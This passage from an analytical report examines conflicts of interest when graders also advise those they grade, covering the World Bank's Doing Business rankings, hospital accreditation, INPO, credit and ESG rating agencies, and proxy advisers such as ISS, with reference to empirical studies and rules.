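| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Data on credit law and the time needed to comply with sales tax | First instead of second among the "top improvers" | A senior official wanted to move Jordan out of first place and reward Saudi Arabia | One of the likely motives |
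| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Time needed to comply with sales tax | No change in overall rank | Its tax system resembled Saudi Arabia's, so staff changed both | Only through the Saudi change |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Three reforms left out, and a scoring method changed early | Dropped from the "top improvers" | A senior official did not believe that the reforms were real | None reported |

The World Bank's work with Saudi Arabia is the clearest example of a grader with a stake in its own advice. After the country's disappointing result in the 2019 edition of *Doing Business*, the Bank tried to tie its Saudi advisory contracts more closely to the report's indicators. In January 2019 Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders, gave a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting that the Bank's advice would bring large gains in the rankings. That August, the draft of the next edition ranked Jordan first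 among the most improved countries and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms. After the employee confirmed them, the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's score instead.

Machen and colleagues list several possible motives for Djankov. First place for Saudi Arabia would show that the Bank's advice worked and that the country had spent its money well, and it would fulfill the prediction in the speech. The Bank was also discussing an event for reforming countries that Saudi Arabia would host. The money created a self-interest threat and the speech a self-review threat, and both favored a higher grade. But the evidence about motive is circumstantial. Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it.

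The order of events also resembles the pattern in which a low first grade creates demand for a course and a high second grade makes the course look effective. But the investigators did not find that the Bank had marked Saudi Arabia down unfairly in 2019. The Bank may have given the first grade honestly and still created demand for the advice.

Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank while the Bank was trying to persuade its member governments to put in more capital. Machen and colleagues found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and then its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team for a better result. A few team leaders looked for data points open to some "reasonable question" and changed three. The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report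 after investigation* quotes Georgieva as fundamentally disagreeing with the findings about her role.

A ban on selling advice would probably not have protected the Chinese data, because the Bank would still have needed China's capital. It also would not have protected Azerbaijan, whose score fell because of one official's suspicions. Paid advice therefore seems a likely motive for one of the four alterations, with a second following from it. That is serious, but it doesn't support the claim that governments bought their ranks.

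Most of the employees whom Machen and colleagues interviewed raised the conflict between scoring countries and advising them, though they were not accused of anything themselves. Colleagues from the advisory side had lobbied them to credit reforms by client governments. For a time the Bank also let members of the *Doing Business* team advise governments, provided that they did not score a country on the indicators they had advised it about. Several employees told the investigators that such conflicts were impossible to avoid. The Bank had ended the practice by the time of the investigation.

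Internal review did not catch the problem either. Three levels of staff were supposed to approve each data point, but the World Bank's auditors found that five of the nine irregular changes the team reported had passed all three. The reviewers worked for the managers who wanted the changes. Many feared retaliation, and those on short contracts also feared losing their jobs and, in some cases, their right to stay in the United States. Making a review team formally separate gives little protection if the people who want a certain grade control the reviewers' careers.

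Even without any falsified data, the rankings could have misled the governments that learned from them, because a government that followed the index closely would earn a high score whether or not the index was right. Alfaro and colleagues report that some governments resisted sound technical advice from the Bank's own experts because it conflicted with the index's emphasis on deregulation. The index also mostly measured what the law required of a hypothetical company rather than what real companies experienced. The Bank cited academic papers in support of nine of its indicators, but only one of these papers tested whether a change in a country's score went with an improvement in the relevant outcome.

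### What replaced *Doing Business*

The World Bank cancelled *Doing Business* in September 2021. Alfaro and colleagues had recommended that it stop ranking countries, publish the data so others could check its calculations, and reduce the conflict of interest with its advisory work. NDTV also quoted them as saying that the Bank should not score governments while being paid to coach them on their scores.

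The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), has a branch that compares regions and cities within a country. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) describes how it works. A local firm finds private experts such as lawyers and accountants, Bank staff check their qualifications, and the experts then supply much of the data. Surveys of real companies supplement their answers, which addresses one of the main criticisms of the old index. The team compares its results with those of the global edition and puts the report through a formal review. The manual also has a section on dealing with undue pressure on the data.

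However, the manual classifies these assessments as advisory products and lets client governments pay for them through Reimbursable Advisory Services, the same kind of contract the Bank had with Saudi Arabia. The client government helps choose the topics and locations, and the timetable takes the country's political cycle into account. A government that wants to find its weak spots may have good reasons to pay for an assessment, which is different from paying for lessons on how to score well. But the Bank has a financial reason to keep the governments it assesses satisfied, and a government that can steer the choice of topics could avoid embarrassment without anyone altering the data.

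### Hospital accreditors that sell rehearsals

The Joint Commission, a private American organisation, inspects and accredits hospitals. Since 1986 it has had a non-profit affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, which sells consulting to hospitals and can help them prepare for inspection. A hospital must meet federal conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay it. In 2003, more than 80% of hospitals used Joint Commission accreditation to show that they met most of these conditions, according to *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), a report by GAO, the office that investigates for Congress.

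In this case, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, oversees the hospital. The conflict comes from advising and grading the same hospital. Neither the Joint Commission nor its affiliate judges whether CMS is a competent regulator.

The Joint Commission and its affiliate relied on a firewall, a set of rules to keep information from passing between them. According to Credentialing Resource Center's *GAO wants continued monitoring of Joint Commission/JCR firewall*, it was meant to stop the affiliate from giving the Joint Commission the names of its clients. Both organisations began to strengthen the firewall in 2003, partly by monitoring compliance more closely. Inspectors who don't know which hospitals bought advice cannot deliberately favour them. But a firewall does not stop the two organisations from making the same mistakes, because the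 affiliate teaches hospitals to meet the same standards that the inspectors apply. Pete Stark, a congressman who had asked for the investigation, was not satisfied and pointed to its finding that the Joint Commission had substantial control over the affiliate.

State inspectors regularly re-examined, for CMS, a sample of the hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. *JCAHO under fire again* (2006), a trade article, reports that GAO concluded in 2004 that the Joint Commission's process had failed to identify most of the hospitals in which state inspectors found deficiencies. Critics in Congress raised this finding together with the consulting business, but it does not show that consulting was to blame. An accreditor can also miss problems because its methods are poor or its visits too short. To separate these causes, one would need to know whether the Joint Commission missed more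 at hospitals that had bought advice than at hospitals that hadn't.

In February 2024, CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* proposed limits on the consulting that accreditors may sell to the institutions they accredit. CMS was concerned that accreditors often sold this help just before an inspection, according to MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz*. CMS issued the final rule on June 12, 2026. It covers nine accreditors and more than 9,000 health care providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*.

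According to RISE Health's *CMS tightens oversight of accrediting organizations*, the final rule bars an accreditor from running a mock survey, a rehearsal of the inspection, for a provider it accredits before the first inspection or within 12 months of a re-accreditation. Inspectors must also disclose their ties to providers each year, and inspections must be unannounced. The rule takes effect on June 16, 2027, so nobody yet knows whether accreditors' verdicts will change. It requires a cooling-off period rather than full separation, and the 12-month period is half as long as the interval in the old international standard for certifying people.

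Another part of the rule may make lenient inspections harder to discover. The AHA, the American hospitals' trade association, notes that CMS will phase out repeat inspections by state agencies to reduce the burden on providers. State inspectors will instead accompany and observe the accreditor's team. Accreditors' inspectors must also take the same basic courses as state inspectors. Both changes should make inspections more consistent. But the repeat inspections provided a second check, and GAO learned from them that the Joint Commission had missed so much. Two teams that took the same courses and visit on the same day will probably disagree less often, even when both are wrong, and an accreditor may be unusually careful while the state is watching.

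### The nuclear industry's own inspector

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) trains American nuclear plant operators, grades their plants, and has a good reputation. Utilities founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Claims Journal (2010) reported that, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for oil drilling. Wolak and Taylor compare the regulation of nuclear power and finance, and credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

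INPO is strict with the nuclear companies it inspects, even though they fund and oversee it and lend it some of its inspectors. By the reasoning that applies to the World Bank, those ties should make it lenient. A common explanation for its strictness is that nuclear companies share the cost of one another's accidents. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the federal nuclear regulator, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, created a "suicide pact" by making the plants one another's insurers. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

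Shared liability could make a grader strict. Suppose 50 plant owners would split the $10 billion cost of an accident equally, and a $30 million repair at one plant would lower the chance of an accident there by one percentage point. The repair would save the industry an expected $100 million, but the plant's owner would save only $2 million and may prefer not to make it. The other 49 owners would together save $98 million, so an inspector who answers to all 50 has good reason to insist on the repair rather than give a lenient grade that pleases one owner at the others' expense.

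The example leaves out the owner's risk of losing the plant itself, which is a strong reason to be careful. It also shows that splitting the cost weakens each owner's incentive to pay for repairs, so shared liability improves safety only if the other owners learn about the fault and can put pressure on its owner. INPO has ways of doing both. Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists numerical grades, blunt language, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons it works. The insurance is also largely mutual. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that Nuclear Electric Insurance, which belongs to its members, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities.

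The timing fits the explanation less well. By Devanney's own account, the companies grasped what the liability law meant for them only "belatedly", after Three Mile Island. If shared liability had been enough, they would have had a reason to set up a strict inspector before the accident. They also learned from the accident that a disaster at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, stresses the industry's recognition that one company's actions affect every nuclear utility. Fear of a shared backlash would give competitors a reason to want strict grades even if each company paid for its own accidents.

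The federal regulator also inspects the plants, so safety does not depend on INPO alone. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, wanted any similar body for oil to be in addition to strong federal regulation. Because both INPO and the regulator oversee the nuclear plants, it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to INPO. It is harder still to tell how much of INPO's strictness is due to insurance, because the country has only one such institute and no otherwise similar industry that lacked the insurance.

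New companies may soon provide a better test of Devanney's explanation. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO. Their reluctance is weak evidence so far, because a startup that has not yet built a reactor has little to insure. The explanation would gain support if insurers refused to cover these companies until they joined. If they can insure and run reactors without joining, insurance puts less pressure on companies than Devanney believes.

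INPO also keeps its grades confidential, which may help explain why it can both coach and grade. A plant can't advertise a good grade, so it has less reason to press for one than a government that wants to rise in a public ranking. Company heads who want to know which plants endanger their own business need accurate grades. But because the grades are confidential, outsiders can't compare them with later accidents and shutdowns, and have to take much of INPO's reputation for strictness on trust.

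### Which case comes closest to the dual role

The World Bank's work with Saudi Arabia is the closest example of one body both teaching and grading an overseer. The Bank advised the Saudi government on how to regulate companies, publicly predicted that the advice would work, and then graded the result for readers around the world. The Joint Commission and INPO grade the institutions that run hospitals and reactors, so their conflict comes mainly from advising the institutions they grade. The economics course for judges taught overseers but did not grade them.

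*Doing Business* is an imperfect comparison because it graded a country's rules more than its officials' skill in supervising companies. The World Bank also had interests that a governance consultant lacks, including a need for capital from the governments it ranked. But its staff eventually reported the false data, and its auditors and an outside law firm investigated. A board that buys a course and then an evaluation from the same consultancy will rarely have anyone able to report or investigate a false result.

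## Credit rating agencies that sell other services to the issuers they rate

The World Bank case involved only a few altered grades and several possible motives, so it gives little idea of how often side income influences a grader. Credit rating agencies have rated thousands of companies, and investors later learn which ones defaulted, so researchers can measure whether an agency rates companies more favorably when they also buy its advice.

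### Why companies pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. An issuer is a borrower that raises money by selling bonds. The scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down through AA, A, BBB and lower grades to D for default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into steps called notches, so AA is one notch below AA+. Ratings of BBB− and above are called investment grade.

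Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, describe an Indian rule that allowed insurers in the pension business to hold corporate bonds only if the bonds were rated AA− or better. A company whose bonds were rated A+, one notch lower, could not sell them to those insurers.

Some agencies sell ratings to investors by subscription. But a rating is useful to everyone who might buy the bond and hard to keep secret, so each investor would rather let someone else pay for it. The issuer has a stronger reason to pay, because a published rating can attract buyers and lower the interest it owes. Agencies therefore mostly charge issuers, which want high ratings, for opinions meant for investors. In 2009 the SEC, the American securities regulator, reported that issuers had paid for over 98% of the outstanding ratings from the agencies registered with it.

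Moody's and S&P, the two largest American agencies, both used to charge investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, though the agencies rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy would have moved both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why the difference disappeared.

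The average rise was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Side services are unlikely to have caused the rise, since S&P's service for telling companies how a planned deal would affect their rating, for example, dates only from 1997.

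A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Perhaps companies share more information with an agency they have hired. There is good evidence that charging issuers raised ratings, but researchers disagree about whether it made them less reliable.

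### Indian companies that bought advice from their rating agency

Rating agencies also sell issuers risk management advice, help restructuring debts, and assessments of how a merger or a share buyback would affect their rating. Outsiders usually can't see which issuers buy these services. But in May 2010, India's securities regulator ordered agencies to disclose every year how much of their income from each issuer came from services other than rating.

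Baghai and Becker matched these disclosures to the ratings of 7,083 Indian companies from 2010 to 2015. Three of the five agencies in the data sold such services: CRISIL, majority-owned by S&P's parent company; ICRA, half-owned by Moody's; and CARE. During the period, 473 of the companies bought services from an agency that rated them.

Companies that bought other services from their rating agencies had ratings about three notches higher than other companies in their industries. Most of that gap arises because strong companies buy more advice, not because agencies do them favours. Agencies had sold services to the issuer in 31% of the cases with an AAA rating but in fewer than 1% of those below investment grade.

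The main analysis therefore compares the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. If a company bought advice from CRISIL but not from ICRA, and CRISIL rated it AA while ICRA rated it AA−, the company's own strength cannot explain the difference. Baghai and Becker also adjusted for how strict each agency was overall that year. After both steps, an agency that sold a company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not, which is equivalent to giving three in every ten such clients one extra notch.

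The estimate rests on less data than the sample size suggests. The disclosures cover 1,165 cases, each a year in which an agency both rated a company and sold it another service. The company had a rating from a second agency that year in only 562 of these cases, and the rest have no other rating for comparison.

Companies that paid more also received higher ratings. Baghai and Becker estimate that ratings were 0.4 notches higher for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of one plus the fee in millions of rupees. Doubling the median fee, from 0.52 million to 1.04 million rupees, raises that logarithm by only 0.29, which corresponds to about 0.12 notches, rather than the 0.4 or so that they report for a doubling. In the strictest version of the analysis, the previous year's payments mattered at least as much as the current year's, so a short cooling-off period might not remove the effect.

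The gap was about one notch among a subset of companies whose ratings differed between agencies. Each had a rating just below AA− or BBB− from an agency it did not pay for advice, so these companies had the most to gain from a higher rating elsewhere. But the researchers selected them partly because an agency they did not pay for advice had rated them low, and that selection alone tends to make the paid agency look generous. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this result.

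### Favour or better information

The higher rating from the agency that sold the advice might be correct. Its consultants may have spent months inside the company and found strengths that other agencies missed, or their advice may have made the company safer in ways that others had not yet noticed.

Default rates can help check whether agencies rate their advisory clients accurately. In the Indian data, 2.3% of BBB ratings and 5.4% of BB ratings were followed by a default within a year. If the agencies rate their advisory clients accurately, clients rated BBB should default about as often as other BBB companies. If a fifth of those clients belonged in BB, their default rate would be about 2.9% (0.8 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 5.4%).

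Baghai and Becker found that, among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from the agency had a default rate about one percentage point higher. The average for the whole sample was 3.8%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agencies had discovered hidden strengths in their clients.

The default test is less exact than the comparison of ratings. Whether a company defaults doesn't depend on which agency rates it, so the researchers had to compare different companies. No company rated AAA or AA defaulted, and about two thirds of the cases involving other services were in those two grades, so the evidence comes from the remaining third. Below investment grade, the difference in default rates was about 12 percentage points, but that figure is based on fewer than 50 cases involving other services.

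Even if the ratings were too high, the agencies may not have raised them in return for consulting fees. Baghai and Becker point out that companies might learn from the consulting work how to "game" an agency's models. The analysts could then apply the models honestly and still give a weak company a high rating. The data cannot separate this from deliberate leniency.

The default test doesn't rule out another explanation either. A company with two ratings may prefer to buy advice from whichever agency already rates it higher. If those higher ratings were honest mistakes, the agency's advisory clients would have both higher ratings and more defaults, even though selling advice had not influenced the ratings. This would still be worrying, because agencies would learn over time that generous mistakes, unlike strict ones, bring in business.

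Indian agencies say that firewalls already separate their rating business from their other businesses, according to Business Standard. The agencies that Baghai and Becker studied also had firewalls and sold other services through separate subsidiaries, but clients of those subsidiaries still received higher ratings. A firewall can keep a salesperson from pressuring an analyst, but it doesn't stop a client from using what it learned through the other services to impress the analysts who rate it.

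### When Moody's and S&P bought environmental and social raters

ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and how the board operates. Investors pay for most of these ratings. In 2019 Moody's bought a majority of the ESG rating agency Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG rating arm of RobecoSAM. Both ESG raters then belonged to firms whose valuable customers included companies that paid for credit ratings.

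Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, examined whether the ESG raters then rated those companies more favorably. They compared changes in clients' ESG ratings with changes for non-clients, using ratings from three other agencies, Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics, as a benchmark. From more than 25,000 ratings, they estimate that clients gained about 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a company from the middle to about the 57th percentile.

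ESG ratings rose more for clients that did more credit rating business with the rater's new owner. The higher ratings also helped clients issue more green bonds, which fund environmental projects, and helped Moody's and S&P keep their credit rating business. The ESG ratings became worse at predicting later news about the companies' conduct, whereas they should have improved if the owners had passed on useful knowledge about their clients.

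Jiang and colleagues studied a change in who paid for the rating. In the ESG case, investors paid for the ratings throughout, but the other business at stake changed. Grades rose in both cases, which suggests that changing who pays would not be enough if the evaluator's owner still sold something else to the company. The ESG raters had not advised the companies, so reluctance to criticise their own work cannot explain the rise in ESG grades.

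A shared owner may have a similar effect even without a client relationship. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that ESG raters gave higher scores to companies that shared a large institutional investor with them. Agencies without that tie gave the same companies lower scores, and the companies that started with high ratings often performed worse later.

### Reputation as a restraint

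Agencies answer such criticism by pointing to their reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* sets out the argument that agencies depend too heavily on investors' trust to risk it for any single fee. The Indian results partly fit this argument, since a gap of 0.3 notches is small and agencies that cared nothing for their reputation would presumably have inflated ratings by more.

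An agency's reputation suffers only if investors notice inflated ratings, though. An investor who holds the bonds of ten companies out of 100 would not notice one extra default a year among the 100, and researchers needed a disclosure law and six years of data to find the pattern. ESG ratings are even harder to check because they have no equivalent of a default, and ESG agencies disagree so much that an inflated score does not stand out. Li and colleagues found less inflation where companies published clearer ESG information or had more long-term institutional shareholders, possibly because somebody was more likely to notice it.

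Penalties can also come years after investors have lost money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave very high ratings to mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, alleging that its business relationships with investment banks had influenced such ratings, and S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015. Adding more agencies does not necessarily help, since earlier research that Baghai and Becker cite found the conflict to be important when competition is high. This raises a concern about proposals to let licensed evaluators compete for clients.

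### What the law allows agencies to sell

Before the financial crisis, rating agencies advised banks on how to assemble mortgage securities to reach a desired rating, then rated those securities. In February 2009, the SEC responded by adding a paragraph to Rule 17g-5 that, in its summary, prohibits an agency "from rating its own work or the work of an affiliate". An agency may not rate an issuer or security if the agency or anyone associated with it has made recommendations to the issuer about the issuer's corporate or legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities. The ban also covers recommendations to the banks that arrange or sell the security.

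Other services remain legal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists payment for them as a conflict of interest that an agency is allowed to have if it discloses the type of conflict and maintains written policies to manage it. Unlike Indian agencies, the agency does not have to publish the share of its income that comes from each issuer. The table applies the rule to some common situations.

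| What happens | May the agency rate the issuer or security? |
|---|---|
| An analyst tells a bank that its pool of mortgages is too concentrated in one region for the rating it wants | Yes |
| An analyst recommends which loans to change to reach that rating | No |
| A sister company of the agency makes the recommendation | No, even with information barriers between the two |
| The agency sells the issuer a service that involves no such recommendation | Yes, if it discloses and manages the conflict |
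| The customer that asked for the rating supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue last year | No |

Some agencies asked the SEC to let affiliates give advice from behind information barriers. The SEC refused because the affiliate's financial success would depend on its clients getting the ratings they wanted, and the common owner could pressure the analysts. The 10% limit on revenue from a single customer covers income from every kind of service, but it hardly constrains a large agency, since one with net revenue of $2 billion could take $199 million a year from one customer.

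Mondaq (2009) quotes the SEC as conceding that the line between explaining and recommending "may be hard to draw in some cases". For example, a bank that learns its mortgages are too concentrated in Florida can work out for itself that it should swap some for mortgages in Ohio, then submit the new pool and see whether the rating improves. Agencies also generally let issuers use their models, so a bank can test many pools before it applies.

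The SEC defended this openness because it lets the market examine the agencies' methods, and because investors want securities with particular ratings. But a bank that keeps adjusting a pool until the model produces the desired rating will tend to end up with loans whose risks the model underestimates. The rating then fails to reveal the risk, even though nobody has given forbidden advice.

The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies similarly bars an agency from advising a company it rates on the company's structure, assets, liabilities or activities, but allows it to sell ancillary services such as market forecasts and general data analysis.

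### The new European rules on ESG ratings

The EU's written rules go further for ESG ratings. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) bars ESG rating providers from offering consulting within the same legal entity, even to companies they don't rate. Consulting includes developing a company's sustainability strategy or its plans for managing sustainability risks. Providers may keep certain other activities in-house if they have adequate safeguards, but not consulting, auditing or credit ratings.

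The regulation also bars individual staff from taking part in a company's rating if an informed outsider would conclude that their financial, personal or business ties to the company compromised their independence. The threats to independence it lists include self-interest, self-review and familiarity, categories that accountants also use.

The European Union began applying these rules on 2 July 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured their effect. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, supervises the providers. Its *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025) contains draft standards on several points, including the separation of activities.

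A separate legal entity may be a weak barrier, because a group can move its consultants into a sister company and keep the profit. Vigeo Eiris was a Moody's subsidiary with its own name and methods when its ratings of Moody's clients rose. The American rule on credit ratings is stricter here than the European regulation, because it treats an affiliate's recommendation as the agency's own. The European regulation also excludes private ratings that a provider gives only to the customer who ordered them, so a company might still buy a practice rating before its public one.

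### What carries over to advisers who grade overseers

The rated companies in all of these studies are clients, not supervisors, but the evidence on self-interest still applies to board evaluations. Indian agencies had well-known owners, firewalls and a legal duty to disclose, and they still gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services. A small consultancy that sells courses to boards would struggle to match those safeguards. The size of the effect doesn't transfer, because 0.3 notches on a credit scale has no equivalent in a board evaluation.

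The possibility that clients learned to game the agencies' models is an even closer parallel to consultants who both teach and evaluate a board. A rating agency's client learns the rating criteria as a by-product of consulting, whereas a board that takes a course from its future evaluator is paying to learn how it will be judged. The board could then score well even if the evaluator isn't lenient.

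Each of the three studies compared different agencies' ratings of the same company, but few boards pay for two evaluations in one year. If evaluators favoured the boards they had taught as much as the agencies favoured issuers that bought their other services, probably nobody would detect it.

If the SEC's distinction were applied to boards, an evaluator could tell directors that they spend too little time on risk, but one that recommended a new risk committee could not grade the board again once the committee was in place. The New Zealand institute's basic evaluation comes with a recommendation for each section of the survey, so the institute would often have to leave the next evaluation to someone else.

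## Proxy advisers and board reviewers that also advise boards

Proxy advisers and board reviewers judge a company's directors, whereas a credit rating shows little about whether directors are good supervisors. Proxy advisers advise institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, on how to vote at shareholder meetings, including on whether to re-elect directors. Both proxy advisers and board reviewers may also sell advice to the boards they judge, which brings them closer than rating agencies to the dual role of teaching overseers and judging their competence.

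### ISS, its consulting arm and Glass Lewis

A large mutual fund may own shares in thousands of companies, each of which asks its shareholders to vote every year on directors, auditors, executive pay and other matters. A fund that studies a proposal carefully bears the whole cost, while the company's other shareholders get most of the benefit. Since 2003 the SEC has also made American funds disclose their votes and voting policies, so they must be able to defend their choices. Lawal's undergraduate thesis at the Wharton School, *Investigating the Impact of Proxy Advisor Conflicts Of Interest on Shareholder Value* (2020), explains how these pressures led funds to buy voting recommendations from specialists.

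Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the proxy advice business. ISS sells voting recommendations to investors, and a separate arm, ISS-Corporate, sells governance consulting to the companies whose shareholders are voting. Glass Lewis also sells recommendations to investors, but according to Lawal, it had no similar consulting business in 2020.

Executive pay shows how ISS can both teach and judge an overseer. A board sets the pay of the managers it supervises, and American shareholders then hold an advisory vote on that pay, called say-on-pay. ISS-Corporate can advise on the pay plan, and ISS recommends how to vote on it. If the directors on the pay committee use the advice, ISS is judging an overseer that its own consultants taught. If the managers use it to defend their own pay, the conflict comes from advising the party being overseen. An outsider would struggle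 to tell which has happened.

ISS's voting rules are detailed enough to give companies a reason to seek help with them. Akin Gump's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* describes a rule under which ISS recommends voting against preferred shares that carry more votes than common shares, with two exceptions. One covers shares that convert into common shares and vote as if they had already converted. The other covers extra votes that are temporary, apply only to limited matters and follow the proportions in which common shareholders vote. A company that knows the exceptions can redraft its proposal to fit one of them, and the new version may be fairer to shareholders or just better worded.

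Investors pay for ISS's recommendations, which is the kind of funding many reformers want for other evaluators. Investors also paid the ESG raters that Moody's and S&P bought, but those raters' grades for their new owners' clients still rose. According to ISS's *Policy Regarding Disclosure of Significant Relationships* (2024), some of its investor customers are listed companies or belong to one. ISS may therefore judge the board of one of its own customers, even if ISS-Corporate has never sold that customer anything.

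### How many votes a recommendation moves

Advice on how to satisfy ISS is worth buying only if ISS changes how investors vote. Counting how often investors vote as ISS recommends would exaggerate its influence, because many would have noticed the same faults in a company and voted the same way without its recommendation.

Lawal summarises two estimates of how much ISS recommendations affect shareholder votes. Choi, Fisch and Kahan studied uncontested director elections and found that a recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of the votes. They think much of this influence comes from ISS gathering information that its subscribers consider important. Malenko and Shen found a much larger effect on say-on-pay votes in 2010 and 2011, when a negative recommendation cut support by 25 percentage points. They used a cutoff in ISS's rules that made companies on one side more likely to get a negative recommendation.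 Companies just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a sudden drop in support there is probably due to ISS. The estimate is most reliable for companies close to the cutoff, where the recommendation could easily have gone the other way.

The incentive to buy advice is probably strongest on pay, because losing votes is more likely to change the outcome. A director who would have won 95% of the vote can lose 10 points and still win comfortably, but a pay plan that would have won 70% fails if it loses 25 points.

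Companies tend to give higher estimates of proxy advisers' influence than researchers do. An ExxonMobil executive complained in 2012 that 20% to 25% of the votes at the company's last annual meeting had automatically followed proxy advisers' recommendations. ISS responds to such complaints by saying that it works in a competitive market and that nobody has to buy its services.

Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, whose work Lawal also reviews, found that many companies changed their pay programmes before shareholders voted, in ways likely to please proxy advisers, and that share prices tended to fall in response. In a field study, Hayne and Vance found that boards often adopted the advisers' "best practices" even when no adviser had criticised them and shareholders had not voted against them.

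These findings come closest to showing that boards share an error. If investors were right to mark the shares down, the boards had learned a mistake from ISS and could expect ISS to rate them more favorably for it. But rewriting a pay plan shortly before a vote may also suggest that a company expects trouble, and investors may have been reacting to that. Boards could also learn what ISS favored without a consultant, because ISS publishes its voting rules. Closing ISS-Corporate would remove a source of income that might bias ISS, but boards would still write their pay plans to fit those rules.

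### Whether ISS favours companies that might buy its advice

In 2007 GAO reported that ISS's business model was the most commonly cited potential conflict in the industry. Critics told GAO that companies might feel obliged to buy consulting from ISS to get good voting recommendations. ISS had taken steps to reduce the conflict, but some of the industry analysts GAO contacted doubted that those steps worked. The SEC's staff had taken a more lenient view in a 2004 letter, which told fund managers that a proxy adviser could count as independent even if the company it was making recommendations on also paid it for governance advice. The staff withdrew the letter in 2018.

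GAO collected opinions, which cannot establish whether ISS's recommendations are biased. The obvious test is to compare how ISS treats ISS-Corporate's customers with how it treats other companies, as Baghai and Becker did for Indian rating agencies. But the customer list is not public, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs.

As Lawal describes it, Tao Li's *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (2018) used the growth of Glass Lewis to examine how ISS's recommendations on a company changed once Glass Lewis began to cover it. ISS can favour management at little risk when it is a company's only adviser, because investors have nothing to compare its recommendations with. Favouritism is easier to notice once a rival with no consulting customers publishes a second opinion.

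Li found that ISS became less friendly to a company's management after Glass Lewis started covering that company. Li concludes that conflicts of interest are a concern in the industry and that competition can partly reduce them.

The change fits Li's explanation, but it could have other causes. A firm with no consulting business might check its work more carefully once a rival's report could expose its mistakes. Glass Lewis may have chosen to cover companies that were starting to worry investors, in which case ISS would have become stricter with them anyway. Favouritism would be the more convincing explanation if the change were concentrated among ISS-Corporate's customers.

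Li's conclusion about competition seems to contradict research on credit ratings, which found that the conflict of interest matters when competition is high. The findings may differ because rating agencies compete for issuers, which want high ratings, whereas Glass Lewis competes with ISS for investors, who want sound advice. If so, a new competitor reduces bias only when the people who rely on an evaluation choose the evaluator.

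More competition may also make voting decisions worse. In a theoretical model by Malenko and Malenko, reducing proxy advisers' market power can have this effect because when advice is cheaper, more investors rely on it instead of doing their own research, and more of them then share the adviser's mistakes.

### What the stock market makes of the conflict

Lawal used share prices to study the question. If investors believe ISS's consulting business helped a company's management win a vote it should have lost, the company's shares should fall when the result comes out.

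The sample was 1,366 annual meetings of large American companies from 2013 to 2017. Glass Lewis does not publish its past recommendations, so Lawal used the votes of Neuberger Berman, a fund manager that had adopted Glass Lewis's recommendations as its guidelines. Lawal counted a meeting as suspicious if ISS backed management on every proposal, Glass Lewis opposed it on at least one, and management won every vote. About 240 meetings met this definition, judging from Lawal's figures.

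On the day of a suspicious meeting, the company's shares returned on average 0.15 percentage points less than the market's movement would predict, which is $75 million for a company worth $50 billion. If there were no real effect, chance would produce an average at least that far from zero about 6% of the time. At the other meetings, shares returned 0.06 percentage points less than predicted. The difference between the two groups, 0.09 percentage points, could easily be due to chance.

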